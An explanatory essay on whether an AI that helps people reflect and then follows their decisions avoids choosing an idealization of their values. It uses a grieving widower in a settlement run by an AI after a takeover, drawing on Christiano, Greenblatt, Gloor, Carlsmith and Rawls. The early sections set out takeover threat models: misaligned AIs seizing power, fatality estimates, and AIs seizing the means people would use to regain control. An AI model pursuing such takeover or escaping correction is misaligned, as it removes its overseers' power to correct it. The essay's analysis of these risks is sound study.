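# Does giving people the means to reflect spare an AI from choosing an idealization of human values?

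## What a slightly kind AI would have to decide

In moral philosophy, an idealization is a rule that replaces a person's present preferences with those they would have under specified better conditions, such as knowing all the relevant facts or having had longer to think. Philosophers use idealizations to explain how people can be wrong about what they want, even if there are no truths about value independent of anyone's attitudes. Idealizations also matter in practice, because anyone who has the power to help others and wants to do so on their terms will meet requests that rest on a mistake, conflict with each other, or come from a passing mood. A very powerful AI would meet such requests from everyone it dealt with.

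One proposal, process-based kindness, tries to help people without computing what they would ideally want. The AI gives them time, information, resources and safety, lets them work out what they want, and goes by what they decide. Critics reply that any such arrangement determines what people learn, in what order, and when the process ends, so whoever designs it has still chosen an idealization.

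The dispute matters most when the people affected cannot bargain, as would be the case after an AI takeover. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped invent the method of training models on human feedback, described such a takeover in a lecture series in Toronto in November 2026. As Paul Wells reported in *Driverless* (2026), Christiano meant that AI systems pursue goals of their own and nobody, however powerful, can stop them. Christiano sees a high risk of this within three years. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), published the same month, he put the risk for the coming year nearer to 10% than to 1%. He thinks many people might well die in a takeover, and that even if nobody did, it would more or less end human self-determination.

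After that, people's fate depends on what the AI wants. Suppose it mostly wants things unrelated to humans but also cares very slightly about the people who were there before it.

### What keeping people alive would cost

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023) that an AI with no concern for humans would destroy them, because it could use the energy in the biosphere and the Sun and would have reason to stop humanity from building a rival. Christiano replied in a comment that the argument needed numbers. He guessed that killing everyone would gain the AI between a billionth and a trillionth more resources. Much of that gain would come from speed, because an AI that keeps the Earth habitable has to industrialize a little more slowly. Christiano guessed that the delay would be closer to a month than to a year.

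Christiano calculated that a trillionth would be about $100 a year for the whole of humanity, or one cent for every 800,000 people. Human societies spend far more than that on protecting the environment, and would do so even to treat fictional characters well or to respect gods whose existence they doubt. When so little is at stake, a tiny preference is enough to settle whether people live, though Christiano added that an AI might slightly dislike humans and so prefer that they die. He still put the chance that a takeover kills billions at around 50%, chiefly because AIs at war with one another, or too weak to win without killing, could not accept even a few days' delay.

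Ryan Greenblatt gave a fuller version in 2025, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. Greenblatt defines a takeover as misaligned AIs seizing effectively all power, other than through deals with humans that the AIs mostly honour. After such a takeover, keeping humans physically alive would probably delay the AIs' industrial expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. That would take well under a billionth of the resources the AIs could eventually reach. Uploading people, which means scanning their brains and running them as software, might take more like a trillionth.

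Greenblatt thinks it about 85% likely that AIs in this position would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive, either because they care or because some other party would reward them for it. That motive might not be enough if an impatient AI were unwilling to accept a month's delay, if rival AIs were racing too hard to spare anything, or if the AI never got round to it, as human organizations seldom get round to their smallest priorities. Greenblatt puts the chance of such failures at roughly 20%, which leaves about a 70% chance that a slight motive exists and is enough to prevent mass death from industrial expansion. After adding deaths from the takeover itself and from hostile motives, Greenblatt guesses that about half of all people die and that extinction is 25% likely. Greenblatt offers these as low-effort notes on a speculative topic, and the percentages deserve no more weight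 than that. The estimate of the resources needed to keep people alive is more reliable, because even if it were wrong by a factor of a hundred, the AI would need to give up only a small share of its resources.

Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky doubt that the care would arise at all. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that AIs probably will not pick up preferences from whatever concepts occur in their training data, and that an AI's other preferences would distort any slight preference about humans. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), Yudkowsky adds that an AI would not have a reason to spare Earth's sunlight just because it would be giving up very little. He compares Earth's share of the Sun's output to $77 out of a $170 billion fortune, which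 a billionaire does not send you even though the amount is tiny to him.

Suppose that they are wrong, and that the AI does care.

### Why caring is not yet an instruction

An AI that devotes a trillionth of its resources to humans still has to decide what to do for them. Greenblatt points out that an AI with only a very small motive to keep humans alive might still boil the oceans, as long as it first moved everyone into a shelter. Preserving the Earth takes more resources than building the shelter, which takes more than uploading people. A person might care very much which of these the AI chose, but the aim of keeping people alive doesn't determine the choice.

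*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, an essay on a future in which AIs leave humanity a small share of the universe, argues that a superintelligence can run short of matter and computing power but not of skill. Within whatever share it sets aside, it can help people about as well as possible, so it would have a poor excuse for helping crudely and would need to know what helping them well means.

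That depends on what the AI cares about. In the discussion under his own post, Soares compared the AI to people who set out to preserve the natural world but end up redesigning it, because they also want to end the suffering of wild animals or to suit their own taste. An AI that cared about humanity in this way might leave a facsimile of it. In *Being nicer than Clippy*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes niceness from this sort of preference for how matter is arranged. (Clippy is the field's stock example of an AI that wants only paperclips.) In Carlsmith's sense, a nice person who woke up among aliens would not kill them, even if the aliens wanted quite different things and the person was strong enough to get away with it.

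The proposal needs this kind of niceness, which is care for particular people who have values of their own and aims to help them on their terms. But "their terms" is still vague, and Soares and Yudkowsky list half a dozen incompatible ways to give free people what they want.

The vagueness affects even the count of survivors, because Greenblatt counts people whom the AI uploads without asking as dead unless they would be fine with it on reflection. That phrase is precise enough for a forecast, but an AI acting on it would need more detail. Uploading people may take as little as a thousandth of the resources needed to keep their bodies alive, so a kind but stingy AI would have good reason to ask what a person would accept on reflection. It would then have to decide how much reflection, on what information, and with whom.

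### One request in the settlement

To compare the options, suppose the AI creates a settlement for 1,000 people in a protected habitat. It gives them an energy budget to spend as they like, a library, and an assistant that answers questions. One resident, whose wife died two months ago, asks the assistant for a drug that would make him content for the rest of his life. The AI can make the drug, and it would do exactly what he expects.

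The AI might serve the man's present preferences, in which case it would give him the drug he asks for, which would make him permanently content. It would not need a view about the man he might become, but it would still need some judgement, because he wants other things too. For example, he may want to go on minding when his daughter is unhappy, and permanent contentment could end that. He might also wrongly believe that the effect wears off after a year. He would then be asking for something other than what he was about to get, and the AI could simply tell him so.

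The AI might instead serve his reflective preferences, the ones he arrives at after thinking the matter over. It then has to give him the means to think and wait. The assistant explains what the drug does. He reads, argues with his neighbours, and perhaps spends an evening with someone who took it years ago. Meanwhile he does not get the drug, even though he asks for it every day. The AI holds it back because its effect is permanent, and a man who is content whatever happens has little reason to reopen the question. Somebody therefore has to decide how much time for reflection is enough. Waiting two years might see him through the worst of the grief, but it would also put him through two years of misery that he asked to be spared.

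The AI could instead serve his idealized preferences, the ones he would have under specified better conditions, whether or not he ever reaches those conditions. The AI specifies the conditions (fully informed, say, and no longer in acute grief), works out what that version of him would want, and acts on the answer without needing his agreement. It might refuse him the drug for good, although nothing in his actual life would ever have changed his mind, and by the same reasoning it might give the drug to a neighbour who never asked. The outcome depends heavily on how the AI words the conditions. The informed version of him may well want the drug if being fully informed includes knowing from the inside what the contentment feels like, but he may well refuse it if being fully informed means knowing the facts and remembering his marriage clearly. Nothing about the man himself obviously determines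 which wording is right.

Process-based kindness relies on the preferences people form after reflection. The AI waits for people to reflect so that it doesn't have to specify the conditions for that reflection itself. Whether it really avoids specifying them depends on what the waiting involves.

Lukas Gloor, in *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, divides a reflection procedure into an environment, which is the set of options a person has for thinking things through, and a strategy, which is how the person uses them. The settlement's library, assistant and neighbours belong to the environment. The widower's strategy is whether he begins with the pharmacology or with other people's memoirs of grief, and whom he talks to and avoids.

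Gloor's favourite environment is much more lavish. It might include a mansion on a lake, a superintelligent adviser, and simulations in which copies of the thinker live through different intellectual histories and report back. Gloor uses it as a thought experiment to specify what someone's idealized values would be. The settlement's residents actually live there and go through their reflection for real, and the widower cannot send copies of himself through different histories and compare their conclusions.

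That matters because of path dependence, which means that the end point of reflection can vary with the order or manner of the steps, even when the person covers the same material. One of Gloor's simulations tests for this by having a copy of the thinker read the philosophers Derek Parfit and Peter Singer after a certain influential blog rather than before it. Suppose the widower spends his evening with the contented neighbour before he talks to his daughter, and ends up wanting the drug, but would have turned it down if the two conversations had come in the opposite order. If different runs led him to confidently different conclusions, Gloor would say that his values are under-defined, meaning that there is no uniquely correct answer to what he values. If the AI then went by whatever he decided, its action would depend on the order of two conversations that it may have helped arrange.

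The last term is the stopping rule, which determines when reflection counts as finished and someone may act on the result. In Gloor's mansion, the thinker decides when to conclude and gives the adviser a precise statement of values. In the settlement, reflection could end when the widower says so, after a waiting period that the AI imposes, or by a vote of the residents. An AI that intends to act on what the widower decides needs some rule, because he might change his answer the next day.

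If an AI gives people the means to reflect and then goes by what they decide, has it avoided choosing an idealization of their values, or did it choose one when it chose the means? One position is that supplying the means chooses no standard, because the residents make the decisions, including who decides next, and the AI never has to form a view about the ideal widower. The opposing position is that every reflection procedure is an idealization, because the AI picked a particular library, assistant and waiting period, and these will shape what the widower ends up wanting. An intermediate position is that people can set the terms themselves. On this view, the AI has to begin with some arrangement, but the residents can restock the library, replace the assistant and write their own rule about waiting, so the AI has imposed a standard only to the extent that they cannot change what it gave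 them.

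## The case that supplying the means chooses no standard

Christiano has done the most to work out how an AI could help people without deciding what they should want. He usually imagines an AI that works for people, not one that has taken over from them, but much of his reasoning also applies to the settlement. He wants people to have the time and safety to change however they choose, and he thinks competition seriously threatens this.

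He separates deliberation from competition. Deliberation includes thinking about what we want, learning about the world, talking to each other, settling disagreements and looking for better ways of doing all this. Competition includes making money, racing to build infrastructure, running political campaigns and advertisements, and fighting wars. Competition pushes people to become the kind who can win a fight, to adopt whatever ideas spread best, and to hand decisions to whichever AI is available first. People who are deliberating can wait to hand over decisions until they trust an AI's judgment more than their own.

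Christiano wants to decouple deliberation from competition, so that the conclusions people reach don't depend on how the competition is going. Two rivals, Alice and Bob, could pause their rivalry while they think, but a real pause would have to stop both the fighting and any economic development that might give one of them an edge later, and few rivals would agree to that. With AI they might not need to pause. Each has an AI that earns money, keeps its owner safe and fights if it has to. Eventually the AIs do this so much better than their owners that it makes no difference whether Alice and Bob take part, so they can spend their time thinking. Once Alice knows what she wants, she tells her AI what to do with whatever it has gained.

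Alice's conclusions should then depend little on her AI, because its work is much the same whatever she ends up wanting. Money and safety are useful whether she wants a cathedral or a wilderness, so the AI can pursue them without judging which she should choose. If AIs have goals of their own, however, society ends up pursuing whatever the most capable AIs pursue. Christiano thinks that what people should do with the future ought not to depend on which values were easiest to give a machine.

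In the settlement, the AI has already outcompeted everyone outside. The residents don't have to earn a living or defend themselves, so they already have the conditions that Alice's AI would have had to work for. But they have no AI of their own. The settlement's AI keeps them safe because it cares about them slightly, and if it stopped caring, they would have no other AI to turn to.

Christiano admits the decoupling can't be complete. Talking to other people is part of deliberation, but Alice can use a conversation to mislead Bob or play on his fears. If each expects the other to try this, both have a reason to make themselves smarter faster than they would like. They could live apart for a long time, or agree early not to manipulate each other. Christiano expects any solution to be messy, and he doesn't think an AI that tries to do what its user wants would solve the problem. He also finds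 it a little frightening to lose competition as a check on bad thinking.

Christiano imagines the deliberation as quite ordinary, with people talking, refining their norms, raising children and changing their own nature in small steps, even if technology would let them become much smarter at once. Much of the proposal's appeal is that nobody has to design a way for people to reflect. They already have one, and the AI only has to stop other things from disrupting it.

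### Choosing whom to trust next

An AI that looks after people while they deliberate still has to act, and some of its actions will have effects long after the people have made up their minds. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, suggest how it could choose those actions. Most of their report is about getting an AI to tell people what it knows. In an appendix, they suppose this problem is solved, so that the AI honestly answers plain questions about what its actions would lead to, and they ask how people could use the answers to direct it.

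Asking the AI how good an action's long-run consequences are would be no use, because answering may require concepts that nobody has yet, such as those needed to decide whether some alien form of life matters morally. Christiano and colleagues therefore ask people for a much smaller judgment, about the next 24 hours.

Suppose the AI is considering whether to lock the widower's door tonight. Each option leads to a slightly different widower tomorrow. Today's widower asks about both and learns that one got his dinner and the other missed a meal. He would rather leave his decisions to the one who ate. He looks only at what happened to each man and how much he likes it, and doesn't try to work out where either choice leads in fifty years. By default, he trusts himself tomorrow, because that man is so much like him. But he might choose his daughter instead if he were about to die or thought she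 would decide more wisely.

The person he chooses, H₁, then chooses H₂ in the same way, H₂ chooses H₃, and so on for a long time. Each delegate chooses from all the people in all the futures that the AI is considering. The AI then takes the action that it predicts the last delegate would like best. Since the future is uncertain, each delegate would be choosing a probability distribution over successors. The rule would be to pick the distribution with the highest expected value, as judged by a random member of the previous distribution. This raises problems about combining different people's judgments, which Christiano and colleagues think are solvable but don't solve.

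This delegation chain lets people have preferences about things they don't yet understand. Today's widower can tell whether tomorrow went well, but he has no idea what humanity should do with other galaxies. If each delegate is a little wiser than the one before, a later one will have views on that, and the widower can defer to that delegate. In practice each delegate would also give an opinion on what is happening in the world, so the AI would have some guidance at every stage.

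Small errors at each step could add up over a long chain. Christiano and colleagues accept this risk as essentially inevitable, because people who live without AI also decide day by day what sort of person to be tomorrow.

The AI has to keep people safe, acquire influence that they could use for many different purposes, and hand it over when they have worked out what they want. It doesn't need to foresee the last delegate's opinions in detail to do this. It takes little insight to predict that future people will be unhappy if they have no power. An AI that wanted power for itself would also have to plan for later copies of itself to use what it had gathered, so serving people mostly adds the work of understanding what they mean by "safe" and how they want to change.

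The scheme works only under conditions that its inventors state. It must be fairly easy to keep people safe and reasonably happy while the AI carries out complicated plans. People must be content for AIs to delay anything ambitious and meanwhile provide only the basics, by present moral standards. People must also be basically reasonable, and both they and the AI must be able to follow reasoning at least as complex as the report's. Christiano and colleagues offer the scheme to illustrate what honest answers to simple questions might achieve, without insisting that it is precise or even desirable.

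### From hypothetical people to real ones

Christiano's earlier version, *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012), relied on a person who would never exist. He was trying to state precisely what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls indirect normativity, which means telling an AI how to find out what to pursue instead of telling it what to pursue. Christiano didn't consider his version an adequate solution, but as far as he knew it was the first precise goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences.

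Christiano summarized the idea in a forum post, *Formalizing value extrapolation* (2012). An AI would adopt whatever values an emulated human brain eventually decided on in a hypothetical environment with access to powerful resources. The AI would not have to run the emulation, only reason about what the emulation would probably conclude. People who faced a catastrophe could then concentrate on surviving and leave the philosophy to someone with more time. Christiano added that nobody would want to run an AI with the values he had laid out, but his precise definition let critics identify exactly what was wrong with them.

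They found several problems. A person alone with unlimited computing power might put the job off forever and live for pleasure. Someone who had to build an environment from nothing might make an early choice that influenced everything afterwards. The emulated person might also conclude that selfishness is correct and have the AI serve emulations instead of living people. Christiano himself pointed out that anyone with infinitely powerful computers would soon realize that their situation was hypothetical, and might then change their mind about how much hypothetical people matter.

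Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* defines the utility of a possible world as how good I would judge that world to be "after an idealized process of reflection". The AI should then take the action with the highest expected utility. An AI that follows this formula acts on an idealization, because it uses a judgment that nobody has made, and someone has to decide which process of reflection counts as ideal.

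Christiano later gave two reasons for moving away from the 2012 version. His main concern was that an AI might be able to acquire power but unable to reason about such an abstract definition. His lesser concern was that the hypothetical people would be very unlike real ones and might therefore reach bad, or at least different, conclusions. The delegation chain addresses both concerns by relying on people who live in the real world under their AI's protection. The AI has to predict such people anyway to look after them. These people can still hand a decision to a simulation of hypothetical people, but only if they want to.

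The AI still considers hypothetical people. It compares many possible futures but will bring about only one, so most of the delegates it considers will never live. A chain might even lead to someone in a very unlikely future, whom the AI has had no reason to understand. Christiano wants the delegates to be as similar as possible to the people who will exist, and ideally indistinguishable from them. He also sees a difficulty with regret. A later delegate might realize that the AI made a mistake long ago but keep quiet, because that delegate would never have existed if the AI had avoided it. Christiano says it isn't clear how to handle this.

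### Waiting, objecting and asking

In the settlement, the AI can rely on real people more than the chain does. The chain requires predictions because H₁ lives in the future and the AI has to decide tonight what H₁ would say about H₂. Alice's AI can't avoid this, since rivals would overtake it if it waited. The settlement's AI has no rivals, so it can wait until tomorrow and ask the man. If he says in a year that he doesn't want the drug, the AI isn't relying on a model of him that might be wrong without anyone ever finding out.

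This advantage lasts only as long as the AI can put off the decision without giving up much, as it can with the drug. To put off deciding whether to boil the oceans until the residents have finished discussing how much the oceans matter to them, the AI has to leave the oceans alone in the meantime, which means giving up a lot. An AI unwilling to give up that much to keep options open has to guess what people will eventually say. It is then modelling their future preferences, which process-based kindness tries to avoid.

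Real people can also object. If the AI has a false picture of the ideal widower, the actual widower can't correct it, because the AI already discounts what he says now. If he does the reflecting himself, he can complain that the waiting period is too long or that the assistant keeps steering the conversation back to his wife. This protects him only if he notices what is going wrong and his complaint makes a difference.

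Christiano and colleagues concede that people will not always notice when they have been manipulated. Someone who looks over the past 24 hours can tell that he has eaten and that nobody has shot him, but he may not realize that a clever acquaintance has talked him into something. They imagine a man who watches a ten-second advertisement and decides, five years later, to devote his life to making paperclips. Nothing in those five years looks suspicious to him. They tentatively suggest having the AI compare him with versions of himself who watched other advertisements, since he wouldn't have cared beforehand which one he saw. If nearly all the other versions think the paperclips are a bad idea, the AI should give little weight to the one who likes them. This doesn't depend on anyone understanding how the advertisement worked, but the AI must be able to predict what would have happened in many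 other cases, and Christiano and colleagues are unsure that it could.

Even when people do notice, they may be unable to act. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano compared AI systems to 100 billion employees to whom people have delegated all their work. If that goes badly, the employees may go beyond embezzling money and seize the machinery that people would have used to delegate to someone else. People would then have no alternative, and the employees could stop them from taking back control. The settlement's residents are in this position from the first day. They can correct the AI only as far as it allows, so the right to object protects them only if the AI values their ability to overrule it.

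Another advantage is that the helper needs no theory of value. Christiano recommends giving an AI indirect instructions, such as to do whatever people want and to ask them when the time comes. He thinks these are much less fragile than a description of human values, where a small mistake could be disastrous. *Extrapolating values without outsourcing*, a reply to the 2012 proposal, criticized this feature, objecting that Christiano had only formalized a way of safely outsourcing the problem to a group of emulated humans. It proposed instead to find out how the human brain makes decisions, idealize that procedure by its own criteria, and give the result to the AI. The same objection applies to the delegation chain, except that the work now goes to living people and their successors. A defender of process-based kindness would say that they are the right people to do it.

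The AI still needs to know something about what is good for people, because it has to provide the basics while it waits. Food and physical safety are easy cases. The widower's grief is harder, because someone has to decide whether two miserable years count as a failure to keep him reasonably happy or as a normal part of bereavement. An AI with no theory of value could also do great harm without recognizing it, for example by planning with detailed simulations of people who suffer in them. Christiano would call this a moral mistake by an AI that was still trying to do what its users want. That may be right, but the simulated people would still suffer. So the AI doesn't need a theory of the ideal widower, but it does need a short list of things not to do to anybody, some of which will be disputed.

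### Whether a fair process can make its result right

The points about waiting, objecting and asking all leave open whether people will reach the right answer. One reply is that there is no right answer apart from the one they reach. *A Theory of Justice* (Rawls 1999) gives the classic account of how that could be true.

Rawls distinguishes procedures by whether anyone could judge the result without knowing how it came about. When several people share a cake, the fair result is equal slices, and they can get it by having one person cut the cake and take the last piece. Rawls calls this perfect procedural justice, because there is an independent standard and a procedure that is sure to meet it. A criminal trial also has an independent standard: the court should convict the defendant only if he committed the crime. But no set of rules can guarantee this, and a trial that follows every rule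 may still convict an innocent person. Rawls calls this imperfect procedural justice. Gambling has no independent standard for the result. If people freely make a series of fair bets and nobody cheats, whatever distribution of money results is fair. Rawls calls this pure procedural justice.

If reflection is like gambling, the AI doesn't have to ask whether the widower came to the right conclusion about the drug. It only has to make sure that he reflected under fair conditions. An AI that compares his conclusion with a model of his ideal preferences would be treating his reflection as a trial, which might fail to find a truth that exists without it. In Rawls's scheme, utilitarians treat social institutions this way, because they already judge every outcome by the greatest balance of satisfaction and regard institutions as more or less imperfect means to it. Rawls also says pure procedure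 has the practical benefit that nobody has to keep track of the endless details of individual circumstances, which a helper without a theory of value would hope to avoid.

Rawls adds a condition that favours real over hypothetical reflection. In pure procedural justice, the procedure "must actually be carried out". A distribution isn't fair just because fair bets *could* have led to it, since they could have led to almost any distribution. Otherwise a thief could defend his haul by saying that he might have won it at cards. By the same reasoning, the AI can't justify giving the widower the drug by saying that he might have chosen it after a fair period of reflection. He has to reflect and choose it. The 2012 proposal fails this condition because nobody in it ever reflects. The delegation chain also fails it whenever the AI acts on a prediction of what the delegates would choose. To meet the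 condition, an AI has to wait for people to reflect and choose.

The comparison with gambling has limits. If the widower chooses the drug because he wrongly believes it wears off after a year, he has made a mistake even under fair conditions, as a jury can in a fair trial. Once he has the facts right, the rest of his reflection may resemble gambling, particularly if his values are what Gloor calls under-defined. Most people's questions about what they want will mix the two types.

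Rawls also makes the fairness of the result depend on the fairness of the background. Bets are fair when people make them voluntarily, nobody cheats, and the expected gain is zero. A fair distribution of income and wealth requires a just constitution and just economic institutions, which Rawls spends much of the book describing. Process-based kindness would need a similar account of fair conditions for reflection, and it is much less obvious what corresponds to a bet with zero expected gain. Christiano has a partial suggestion for disputes between people. Alice and Bob would like to agree, before either knows who will end up stronger, to treat each other with respect, but they may not have time. They might at least agree to avoid learning the outcome until they have settled on terms, or to divide resources later according to a careful prediction of what they would have agreed in ignorance.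 This could make a bargain fair, but the AI would still have to decide which library is fair to a grieving man.

### How much the claim asks for

People who say that supplying the means chooses no standard may mean any of three things. The boldest claim is that the AI chooses no idealization at all. In a literal sense, this is true of an AI that waits, because it acts only on preferences the widower actually has when it acts. But it refuses to act on his current ones, and it prefers the later ones because he formed them under conditions it considers better.

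The delegation chain has the same difficulty. Christiano and colleagues consider what would happen if small changes in the air slowly drove people mad. The AI might examine many possible atmospheres, find that people go mad in most of them, and infer from its rule about unusual outcomes that madness is the proper result of reflection. Christiano and colleagues therefore add a presumption in favour of the conditions most like those in which humans have historically lived. This is sensible, but it is a view about which conditions are good for reflection, and without such a view the AI could not distinguish people going mad from people changing their minds.

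A more modest claim is that the AI leaves the choice to the people. It has to set their starting conditions, but they decide what to conclude and who decides next. The delegation chain fits this description well. The widower doesn't have to trust tomorrow's version of himself with the decision, and can pass it to his daughter or even to a machine. The AI has some influence over his options, because he chooses only from the futures it is considering, but it doesn't rank them for him. Under this claim, the AI may have chosen an idealization when it set the starting conditions, but it doesn't also choose the answer. Whether that is enough depends on how much the starting conditions affect the answer.

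The most cautious claim is that the AI may choose badly when it supplies the means, but its mistake will be smaller and easier to repair than a mistake in modelling people's ideal preferences. Suppose the AI makes the widower wait two years when one would have been enough. He loses a year, and he can start complaining in the third month. If the AI instead refuses him the drug because it has a false model of his ideal preferences, it may refuse forever, and nothing he says will count as evidence against the model. A commenter on *Formalizing value extrapolation* made a similar point about the 2012 scheme, where once the AI starts, nobody can stop it from optimizing for whatever the emulation concluded.

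This is the easiest of the three claims to defend, and it is enough to give a slightly kind AI a reason to prefer supplying the means. But it holds only for mistakes that people can still notice and undo, so it fails if the widower reflects badly and then takes the drug, whose effect is permanent. An AI that models ideal preferences also doesn't have to be so stubborn. If it were unsure of its model, it could treat the widower's complaints as evidence, revise the model, and put off anything permanent. It would then behave much like the AI that waits and asks, and the widower would be about equally safe with either.

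## The case that every reflection procedure is an idealization

Even the delegation chain depends on a view about what sort of air is good to think in. Critics of process-based kindness believe that any attempt to help people reflect depends on views like this. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. An AI that helps people reflect has to give its help some definite form.
2. That form determines what people learn, in what order, and when the process ends.
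3. People who go through different forms end up with different values.
4. No fact independent of anyone's values singles out one form as the right one.
5. So whoever sets the form has chosen a standard for what people should want.

Much of this argument comes from philosophers criticizing the theory that a thing is good for you if an idealized version of you would want it. The reflection in that theory is hypothetical, whereas the widower actually reflects, so their objections may not apply to him.

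### What the AI cannot leave open

Help with reflection always takes some definite form, and this is even more obvious for real reflection than for the hypothetical kind. A philosopher can write "suppose he were fully informed" without specifying how, but an AI that builds the widower a library has to choose the books. It also has to decide whether the assistant mentions that the drug's effect is permanent or waits for him to ask, and whether his neighbours live next door or an hour's walk away. Even building no library is a definite arrangement, since he then reads nothing.

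Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue from research in psychology and design that systems which structure people's interactions are "never neutral". Any design makes some actions easier and others harder, and over time this affects what people come to want. They put the point into a simple model. At a given moment the world is in a state x, and a person has preferences θ and beliefs b. The AI takes an action a. It does so within an interaction structure m, which covers how the AI presents information, frames options and asks for input. All five affect what comes next:

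(x′, θ′, b′) ~ P( · | x, θ, b, a, m)

The left side is the world, the preferences and the beliefs one step later, drawn from the probability distribution P. An AI that practises process-based kindness tries to do little through a, beyond keeping the widower fed and safe. But m must take some value, and in this model his preferences next month depend on it. The equation would still hold if they depended on it only weakly.

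For real people, the form only partly determines what they learn, in what order and until when. In Gloor's terms, the AI provides only the environment. The widower chooses the strategy, and he may well ignore the books and go fishing with his brother-in-law. He can also reopen almost any question he has settled. The AI's arrangement limits what he can learn and makes some orders likelier than others, but it sets an end point only for decisions he can't reverse, such as taking the drug.

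### Pitfalls and judgment calls

Some of an environment's effects on people are plainly bad, and a careful designer could prevent them. In *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, Gloor calls these pitfalls. Someone might find the environment so strange that they break down, or commit to some set of values just to be done with it. Someone else might enter a simulation to compare kinds of pleasure, forget the purpose of the experiment, and still be there centuries later. Outsiders might simulate a person's reflection to work out how to influence it. A search for persuasive arguments might turn up one that works only because of a quirk in human minds. Gloor imagines a sweet so delicious that people give up everything else they value to eat more of it, and feel that they have discovered a morality centred on sweets.

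Gloor also describes judgment calls, where neither option is a mistake but the designer or the thinker has to pick one. Someone who reflects alone for years will get lonely and bored, which may affect their conclusions. If they have company, they will want their companions' approval and may grow fond of their companions' values. No number of companions avoids both effects. Whether to allow competition, which Christiano wanted to keep out of deliberation, is also a judgment call. Without rivals to impress, people may think more carefully, but they may also adopt values they could never live by in ordinary circumstances.

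Another of Gloor's judgment calls is awkward for process-based kindness in particular. Some people devote their lives to relieving poverty because they feel desperate about how much of it there is. In a safe environment where nobody is poor, people are less likely to feel this desperation, and so less likely to build their lives around helping others. They may come to treat ethics as an optional personal project. The AI gives the settlement safety and plenty, so its residents may form gentler and less urgent values than they would have outside.

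Even how much to reflect is a judgment call. Gloor contrasts open-minded reflection, in which people put off forming convictions until they have learned as much as possible, with conservative reflection, in which they protect some convictions from the start. Gloor thinks neither is best for everyone. Whoever sets up a procedure has to form convictions about how to do it, and most of us have better-trained intuitions about familiar moral questions than about how to arrange a series of virtual-reality experiments. Suppose one of the widower's neighbours is already certain that she never wants to be someone who is content whatever happens. If the AI makes her spend two years considering the question with an open mind, she risks losing a conviction she thinks is worth keeping.

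Distinguishing pitfalls from judgment calls also takes judgment. Carlsmith imagines a novel that turns most of its readers into egoists, although it contains no falsehoods or logical errors. An altruist learns that it would convert her too. She might consider the book brainwashing, but if she read it she would consider it a revelation. One test for brainwashing is whether the method of persuasion would have worked for any message, as a drug or a hypnotic pattern might. But people also grow attached to whichever town they are born in, and few of us consider that brainwashing. An AI stocking the settlement's library has to decide whether to include the novel, and it can't do so just by checking the book for errors.

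### Whether full information settles the matter

If some fact about the world made one reflection procedure correct, the AI could use that procedure without imposing a standard of its own. Carlsmith argues that no procedure is correct independently of a person's attitudes.

Carlsmith begins with a case where the difficulty doesn't arise. Suppose that Clippy's programmers wrote "maximize paperclips" into a fixed slot in its code. They could make Clippy much better informed and then check that the slot hadn't changed. They wouldn't need to idealize Clippy, since they could read its values from the slot. Humans have no such slot, only a tangle of habits, feelings and half-formed principles that an idealization is supposed to make coherent. We can't require the procedure to preserve a person's values, because on this theory those values are whatever the procedure produces. Nor can we pick the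 procedure that best finds the truth about value, because on this theory there is no such truth apart from the procedure. Yet the theory has to exclude some procedures, since a blow to the head can also change what someone wants.

Carlsmith thinks full information is the best candidate. It prevents plain mistakes, such as devoting yourself to the happiness of a puppy that is really an unconscious robot. It also seems like a natural place to stop, because if the world contains no truths about value, someone who knows all the facts has nothing left to learn from it and no reason to wait.

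To test this, Carlsmith pictures himself with full information. No human brain could hold it, so he imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This being shows him its ideal world, in which tiny mirror-like machines bounce light around in complex patterns. It can't explain their appeal, except to say that the patterns are a bit like happiness and a bit like abstract jazz, though probably not conscious. Carlsmith could instead create a world of happy puppies playing in the grass, but the galaxy-sized Carlsmith warns him that this would be a ridiculous mistake. He knows he would agree if he went through the same process, but he can't tell whether the being sees something precious that he is missing or has turned into an alien. We wouldn't ask a galaxy-sized former ant what an ant really values, and Carlsmith wonders what makes humans different.

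There might also be more than one galaxy-sized Carlsmith, since learning the same facts in a different order could lead to different values. Facts alone may not resolve a person's conflicts either. If nothing the widower knows today can settle whether peace of mind matters more than caring about his daughter, it isn't clear why the remaining facts would. The designer then has to add further conditions, such as empathy, a vivid imagination or a calm mood, and each of these favours some values over others. A designer who requires a calm mood, for example, has to justify preferring the widower's calm judgments to his emotional ones.

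*Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) gives the best reply to this line of thought, in answer to a similar challenge from the philosopher David Enoch. Enoch compares improving our desires to charging a watch's battery. Charging it makes sense because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the time were whatever the watch showed, the watch couldn't be wrong, even with a flat battery. Enoch concludes that people who think our desires make things good for us have no reason to improve those desires first. He suspects those who do so anyway of adjusting the theory to get answers they already believed.

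Sobel replies that there is something independent to get right, namely what each option would be like. To find out which flavour of ice cream someone likes best, you might have her rinse her mouth between samples, make sure she is equally hungry each time, and vary the order. These precautions are meant to give her an accurate impression of each flavour, and you could take them without knowing which she would choose or having an opinion about which she ought to choose. Someone who wants a thing because of a false picture of it wants it only as they wrongly imagine it, so the AI has a principled reason to correct the picture before acting on the desire.

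This rules out many libraries, such as one that left the widower believing that the drug wears off after a year. The AI can know that such a library is bad without any view on whether he should take the drug. But many accurate libraries would remain. The widower also can't clear away the effects of a month of trial contentment before he thinks about his marriage, as a taster can by rinsing her mouth. Sobel had raised a similar problem in earlier work. Nobody can know from experience what all their possible first kisses would be like, because after the first one they have already kissed someone.

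Philosophers who share Sobel's general approach also disagree about the conditions. As Sobel notes, Bernard Williams asked only that people have no false beliefs, while David Lewis asked that they imagine their options accurately. The widower might meet Williams's condition by reading a leaflet about the drug, but meeting Lewis's could take him months and might lead him to a different decision.

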